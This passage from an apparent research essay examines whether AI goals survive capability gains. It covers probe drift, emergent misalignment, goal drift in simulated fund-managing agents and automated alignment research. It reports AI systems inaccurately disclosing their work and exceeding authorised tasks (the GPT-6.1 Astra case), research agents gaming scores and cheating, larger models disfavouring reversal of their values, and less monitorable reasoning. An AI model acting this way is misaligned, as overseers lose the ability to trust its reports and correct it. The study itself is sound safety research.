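But if C and T are equal in every training case, the correction stops early. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, would lower both weights by 0.18, to 0.32 and 0.68. The score is then right in every training case but still depends mostly on the thermometer.

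The reply also fails if the new training is unrelated to the goal, such as when developers spend months improving a delegate's coding. And it doesn't apply to a read-out outside the network, like a monitor built for an earlier version.

### How far features move

Read-outs outside the network are the easiest to study. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes, simple read-outs like w, to detect things such as harmful requests and personal information in the activity of two open language models. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, and measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of data, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less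 precisely without training it further, did so in about 2%.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models had mostly kept the distinctions that the old probes detected. In a smaller set of tests, Duan also fitted a map between the old and new activity without using any labels, and this repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it.

Most of these features probably turned by less than 60 degrees. A 60-degree turn would lower a probe's AUC from 0.95 to about 0.79, if the activity for each class is bell-shaped and spreads equally in all directions, but the median drop in AUC after fine-tuning was only 0.04–0.06. Probes for some concepts degraded much more often than others. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, while probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes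 lost that much in 8%.

Longer training can degrade probes more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a map fitted to the old and new activity restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the change, and the rest involved stretching or mixing features.

Dingeto also tested something close to the reply above, by training read-outs together with the model. In a small artificial setting, independent probes could then recover the chosen content perfectly in all five runs. In a larger test with 512 mostly rare words as targets, the read-outs at first achieved a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, and an independent probe could not recover the words. Dingeto fixed this by changing the training so that always predicting absence no longer gave a low error. Joint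 training can therefore keep a read-out tracking its feature, but only if the training penalises the ways it could stop doing so.

### Behaviour changes before concepts do

A model can also stop acting on a concept long before it loses the concept. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they had written. In one version, the grammar had six interchangeable ways to write each hidden symbol. After a model had learned the language, they fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six ways.

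The share of deleted forms in the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero. But when the researchers put deleted forms in its input, the model still treated them as equivalent to the kept forms and used them correctly to predict what came next. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps, then slowly decayed.

Luo and colleagues traced the decay to random noise in the training updates. A steady push moves a network's parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, but random pushes mostly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If noise causes the decay, a learning rate ten times lower should make the decay take a hundred times as many steps. The change in output has a steady cause, so it should take only ten times as many. The results at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, fitted both predictions.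 Pulling the parameters back towards their original values slowed the decay and could prevent it.

A model that had learned English and French showed a similar pattern. During further training on English alone, it stopped writing good French before the hundredth step, but its representation of French deteriorated only after that step. Until then, it could recover its French immediately.

So a change in behaviour soon after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a concept has changed. The slow decay is more worrying for delegation, because it can happen without any reward for getting the concept wrong. A delegate trained for a long time on work that never involved part of its goal could accidentally lose its understanding of that part.

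### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Most other studies measure what models do or say, which can change for several reasons. Suppose a system told to keep offices comfortable at a reasonable cost starts leaving them cold. This is an ontology problem only if the system's concept of comfort has shifted, so that it now counts a cold office as comfortable. It may instead still classify the office as uncomfortable but give more weight to the cost. Or it may be responding to complaints about heating bills in its immediate context, in which case a fresh copy without them would keep the offices warm.

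Researchers have studied large changes in behaviour through emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues showed this in models trained on examples such as insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, by fine-tuning it on risky financial data. The paper then tried to undo the damage by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations as it writes. The chosen direction represented honesty in the original model.

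| Model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first steering method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, second steering method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because a feature that had rotated by 60 degrees would still have a component half its length along its old direction, so a strong enough push along that direction could still make the model more honest. But the fine-tuned model clearly kept a usable representation of honesty, which fits a change in the weight given to honesty better than a change in the concept of honesty.

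Other work on emergent misalignment also suggests that fine-tuning mostly uses what the model already contains. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour in many domains depends on shared internal directions, which narrow fine-tuning suppresses or reverses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets change in nearly the same direction, though the published evidence comes from copies of a single model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

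This is mildly reassuring about goal translation, since people may be able to restore a priority if the concept behind it is intact. It is weaker evidence about the effects of greater capability, because training on bad financial advice doesn't make a model generally more capable, and the changes that make a successor better at physics or planning could affect its features differently.

### Preferences of larger and newer models

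Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a relation between values and capability by comparing 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers:

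P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities fitted larger models better. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. Linear probes of a model's activity predicted its utilities, more accurately in larger models, so these models may contain something like the read-out in the illustration.

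However, coherent preferences are not necessarily good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

They also asked the models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers add that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Still, the trend is unfavorable for supporters of deferral, who rely on a delegate to accept correction after a bad translation.

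The study compares different models rather than following one as it becomes more capable. It also can't separate differences in models' concepts from differences in how much they value things. Two models may assign different utilities to the outcome "AIs gain the legal right to own property" because they understand ownership differently, or because one cares more about AIs. Either explanation could produce the same utilities.

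Surveys across model generations have the same difficulty. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to 106 language models and scored the answers on ten basic values. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on stimulation, self-direction and hedonism. In GPT-5, universalism replaced self-direction in the top three. Both models were about twice as far from the average human profile as a typical person is.

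Zhang and colleagues report that value profiles become tighter and more distinct with each generation, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They base this on two-dimensional plots, which can distort how spread out the points are. Their figure for the spread of answers also rises, from 0.099 in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.150 in GPT-5. The profiles change between generations, but the evidence that they tighten is weaker.

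Developers also change the data and training methods between generations, so a shift in values need not come from greater capability. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through the training that follows pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, mostly set those values, and later training on people's preferences rarely realigned them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same provider generally prioritise similar values. Developers' choices may therefore explain much of any apparent link between capability and values.

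### Drift without any training

An agent can also depart from its goal during a single run, with no change to its parameters. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed it to pursue the other goal, without instructing it to switch.

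Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget an agent put into the right stocks, compared with when it faced no pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. When the instruction merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more forceful instruction reduced drift substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) in the hardest setting. All four models showed some drift, and they seemed to copy patterns in their own history more as it grew.

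By March 2026, newer models mostly resisted this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran seven of them in the same simulation for 30 steps and saw almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, drifted. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several adopted its behaviour or failed to recover fully. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests.

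In some of these runs, the new agent recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell what it had inherited. Suppose $60 million of a $100 million portfolio is in the wrong stocks. If the agent invests another $20 million correctly and sells nothing, half of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks. So a successor could continue its predecessor's mistake even if it understood its instructions better than the predecessor did.

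In the most direct test, researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

These simulations changed the agents' context. A delegate could in principle acquire a new ontology by reading, without further training, but nothing in the simulations described profits or emissions in new terms. The agents had the concepts they needed but gave too much weight to their immediate context.

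*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) also changed only the context, by letting language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Across 54 runs, the values that all the models shared appeared in the first version and remained in the last. GPT-4o kept the same value vocabulary through more than a hundred revisions, but a blind judge couldn't tell those revisions apart, so they did little to test whether the vocabulary would persist through larger changes. A model can also keep the word "care" in its instructions while its idea of what counts as care changes.

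### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In one prominent case, a laboratory found that a more capable model behaved worse. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of these tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them.

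Training that rewarded the new model for finishing its work could have led it to give the limits less weight, even if it interpreted them as accurately as its predecessor did. The result could also be read as an ontological failure, in which the new model had a different idea of what "authorised" covered, but the first explanation is simpler. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

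The reports contain no measurements of the model's concepts that could decide between these explanations. OpenAI didn't yet know the cause either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to look for it, to reward the correct behaviour in further training, and to keep using the same base model. The case is good evidence that a more capable model can behave worse than its predecessor, but weak evidence about ontology. A useful check would be to show both versions the same actions and ask which were authorised. If their answers matched but their behaviour still differed, the concept would probably not be the cause.

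### An experiment that would isolate a change of concept

None of these studies isolates a change in the concept that a goal refers to. Luo and colleagues come closest, because they tracked a model's representations separately from its behaviour. But they narrowed the model's language, whereas a test of ontological change would need to give the model a finer description of the world. Their model also had no goal beyond predicting text.

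A small simulated world would be enough for a better test. In the first stage, an agent learns to provide warm blocks while using as little fuel as possible. All the training blocks are ordinary, so stronger jiggling of their particles always means more heat flows out. The researchers measure how much fuel the agent will spend on one extra degree. They also offer it an unrewarded choice between a warm ordinary block and a cold stiff one, whose particles jiggle strongly even when cold, like those of the diamond in de Blanc's example. An agent that identifies warmth with jiggling will choose the stiff block.

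In the second stage, the researchers train the same network only to predict how heat flows between blocks of both kinds, with no reward for warming anything. The network has to represent the tendency to give off heat separately from jiggling, which gives it a finer description of the world than it had before. The researchers then repeat both measurements with the same instructions and observations, so that context can't explain any difference.

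| What the second stage changed | Fuel spent per degree on ordinary blocks | Choice between the two blocks at equal fuel cost |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of warmth | Same | Different |
| The weight given to warmth | Different | Same |
| Neither | Same | Same |

Any further training might change the agent's choices, whatever the agent was learning. To control for this, the researchers would train a second copy for the same number of steps to predict only ordinary blocks, and a third to learn something unrelated but equally hard, such as how the blocks' colours fade. They could also use ordinary blocks alone to fit a map from the agent's new activity to its old activity, then feed the mapped activity to the original read-out. If the agent returned to its old choice, that would be good evidence that its choice had changed because a feature had moved.

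Another copy would test the reply that training keeps the read-out in place. During the second stage, it would continue to earn rewards for warming ordinary blocks. If the reply is right, its goal should hold steady. But ordinary blocks never separate jiggling from heat flow, so the goal could still move, as in the read-out illustration. Adding rewarded stiff blocks, first as 0.1% of cases and then as 1% and 10%, would show how many cases that separate the two are needed to hold a goal in place. Developers would want to know that number because people can judge only a limited number of cases for a delegate.

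An agent that changes its choice isn't necessarily making a mistake, since a person who wants to warm a sleeping animal would also prefer the ordinary block. The experiment therefore needs two groups of agents that learn different purposes in the first stage. One group sees that the blocks keep an animal warm, and the other sees that the jiggling stops powder from settling on the blocks. With ordinary blocks, both purposes lead to the same actions. After the second stage, the first group should choose by heat flow, while the second should still choose by jiggling.

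An agent that attached its goal to whichever quantity best predicted heat flow would succeed with the animal but fail with the powder. One that succeeded in both groups would have kept the purpose of its goal under the new description, as supporters of deferral expect of a good delegate. Researchers could repeat the test with networks of several sizes to see whether this becomes more common as capability grows. A version for large language models would have to use invented materials and words, because a model trained on physics textbooks would already have learned the physics that the test relies on.

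## Trials of AI systems doing alignment research

Much of the work in an experiment like that one is engineering, such as building the simulated world and training the copies. The rest is judgement, which includes noticing that "warm" could mean two things and deciding which choice would show that an agent had kept its purpose. A delegate responsible for its successors' goals would have to do both, and people or other systems would need to be able to tell whether it had done them well. In trials published in 2026, AI systems did the engineering well and made fast progress when they could measure their improvement with a score, but they did much worse on open questions.

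### Ten failures with benchmarks

The most favourable trial is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In August, Anthropic published the first version under a bolder title, which said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The team set agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models:

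| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material being processed |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows is false |
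| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what the model doesn't know |

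For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and got a score from a separate evaluator. It then looked at the other agents' results and tried again. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

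Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The evaluator took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven improvement. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, it scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that fails to improve the model on even one benchmark scores zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

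According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so a delegate would probably need several quite different tests of any concept it was trying to preserve.

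*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported in March that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

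Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing a score and couldn't revise them. The agents also had more chances to be lucky, since their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The tests on unseen benchmarks make it unlikely that luck explains the agents' progress, but the comparison with people used the benchmarks the agents had been optimising for.

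On deception, the agents' lead over human researchers was smaller than the headline figures suggest. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic states that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so most of the 65-point difference is between a typical human idea and the best human idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing the checks on general ability. The researchers might have fixed some of these ideas if they had been able to run even one test.

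In a further experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems right for this task, but people had already guided the agents a great deal by choosing the failures and building the benchmarks. The agents also relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

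### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

One part of the study comes close to what supporters of deferral have in mind. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

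Sonnet had been optimising the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, so the score may partly reflect a good fit to the audit. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. This small gap fits the premise of small steps but provides little evidence about larger ones. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, during which a read-out could gradually stop matching the feature it reads.

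A system can also score well despite a serious failure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations missed severe misalignment in one version of a model, which had a strong tendency to take part in a simulation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Research questions without a score

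In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the same model as Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8, and got a very different result. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resembles the data a model for tables was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running language models, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

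The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model that didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on that question, called this "a huge leap".

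Better criticism might not have helped much, because the agents already had AI reviewers that raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer had good judgement or would have rejected anything, since it was never given a good paper.

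Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that one model or its software caused them. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) similarly describes current agents as "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

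In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The outcome of a task such as deciding how to extend a concept would often be uncertain, so the rates could rise a long way without agents getting any better at that kind of task.

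### Which of these tasks resemble goal translation

Of Chen and colleagues' ten failures, reward hacking is the most similar to a bad goal translation, because both can leave a system pursuing a proxy, such as a thermometer reading instead of the temperature. But the people who build a reward-hacking benchmark already know which is the proxy and which is the goal. After a change of ontology, a delegate would first have to notice that one old concept now covered two things.

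Reducing concealed uncertainty would also help, since a successor that admits it doesn't know whether carbon-14 counts as carbon is more likely to ask. The question about data for tables is relevant too, because a system that could tell when new cases no longer resembled the old ones would know when to be careful with its concepts, though not how to extend them.

Researchers could score goal translations, for example with de Blanc's measure of how well two world models fit together. Agents like these could probably optimise that measure quickly for small models. But as the example of the vent showed, a bad translation can get a perfect score on it. The difficulty is finding a measure that rules out such translations.

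Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They also worry about failures so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them. One remedy they suggest is to train a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which failures the next generation will have. This could work for a change of ontology that resembled earlier ones, but no such history would exist for the first system whose model of physics changed.

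### Grading philosophical arguments

Researchers have started to measure the kind of reasoning that goal translation would need. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of how well models reason about questions that experiments and proofs can't settle. The largest contains 560 short texts that each take a position on a subject such as philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Models rate how good each argument is, and the researchers compare the ratings with those of human experts.

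The first test can be scored without knowing which position is correct. Its score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI explains. Because experts don't fully agree, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The second test checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, the model should never rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions, many of them involving copies of the model or accurate predictions of its behaviour.

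The index weights the first test at 60% and the other two at 20% each, so its estimated ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling of the first test in about a year.

This supports the case for deferral, because a delegate that can recognise a bad argument about a concept is more likely to reject a bad translation. But the index measures how well models judge arguments written by others. It doesn't measure whether they can find the right question or complete a research project, which is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trials failed.

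The standard also measures agreement with a small group of experts. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of them, then spent hours discussing their differences. A model that understood a question better than these experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Consistency is a weak test for a different reason, because a system that had replaced comfort with thermometer readings could still have perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences about "comfort".

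### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If delegates become better than people at this work, their overseers will be weaker than the systems they check. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed studying this situation with two language models. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on the labels, mistakes included. Researchers then measure how far the student gets beyond its teacher:

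PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", the fraction of the gap between the teacher's performance and the ceiling that the student closes. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

The problem has since been used to test automated researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five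 days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect the cause was how they had set up the method. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which the researchers had not predicted.

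Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people move on to problems no one can grade. For goal translation, this would mean that a successor could learn from people's imperfect examples and still arrive at the concept they had in mind. The trial supports part of this hope, since the students far outperformed their teacher. But the researchers could measure that only because they had the correct labels, which they had hidden from the agents. For carbon-14 or a mirror-image dog, the teacher's labels may not cover the difficult cases, and there may be no correct labels for comparison.

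One way to test oversight without that difficulty is to use tasks that experts can grade and other people can't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest this for alignment research in general. To apply it to goal translation, an agent could argue that a new financial product counts as "income" under an old tax rule. A person with no legal training would decide whether to accept the argument, and tax lawyers would then judge that decision. This would show which methods of oversight help people spot a badly extended concept, at least where the experts agree.

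### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them is scheming. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people train an agent on their own approval of such work, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. An agent may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them.

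The paper warns that an alignment solution might rely on concepts "alien from human concepts or ontologies". People could insist that the delegate explain its argument in familiar terms, but they would then be relying on that translation to check its translation of the goal, and the same misunderstanding could affect both.

Human research is full of errors too. Physicists accepted for decades that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers can't safely rely on correcting their errors later, because one wrong assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system.

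People can also introduce errors when they combine results that are each sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a successor has mistranslated its goal, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same probe to read the successor's concepts, and there is still a 10% chance that the probe reads the wrong thing, which would make the studies worthless. The chance of a mistranslation is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is fifty times higher.

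Researchers have proposed making hard judgements easier by splitting them into parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges one disputed step. This could work well for some translations. A dog's owner would never have thought to ask about left-handed molecules, but can easily judge a mirror-image dog once a debater points out that it will starve. Bowkis and colleagues caution that some steps will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods don't handle correlated evidence well. Debate would also help less on questions where people have no settled view, such as whether a software copy of an official is still the official.

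Overseers can also read a delegate's reasoning. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to search the records of its own research agents, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the cheating produced the study's best reported methods. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Overseers might also use these records to see a delegate choosing between two readings of its goal, which they could not see from its results alone. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that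 of its earlier models.
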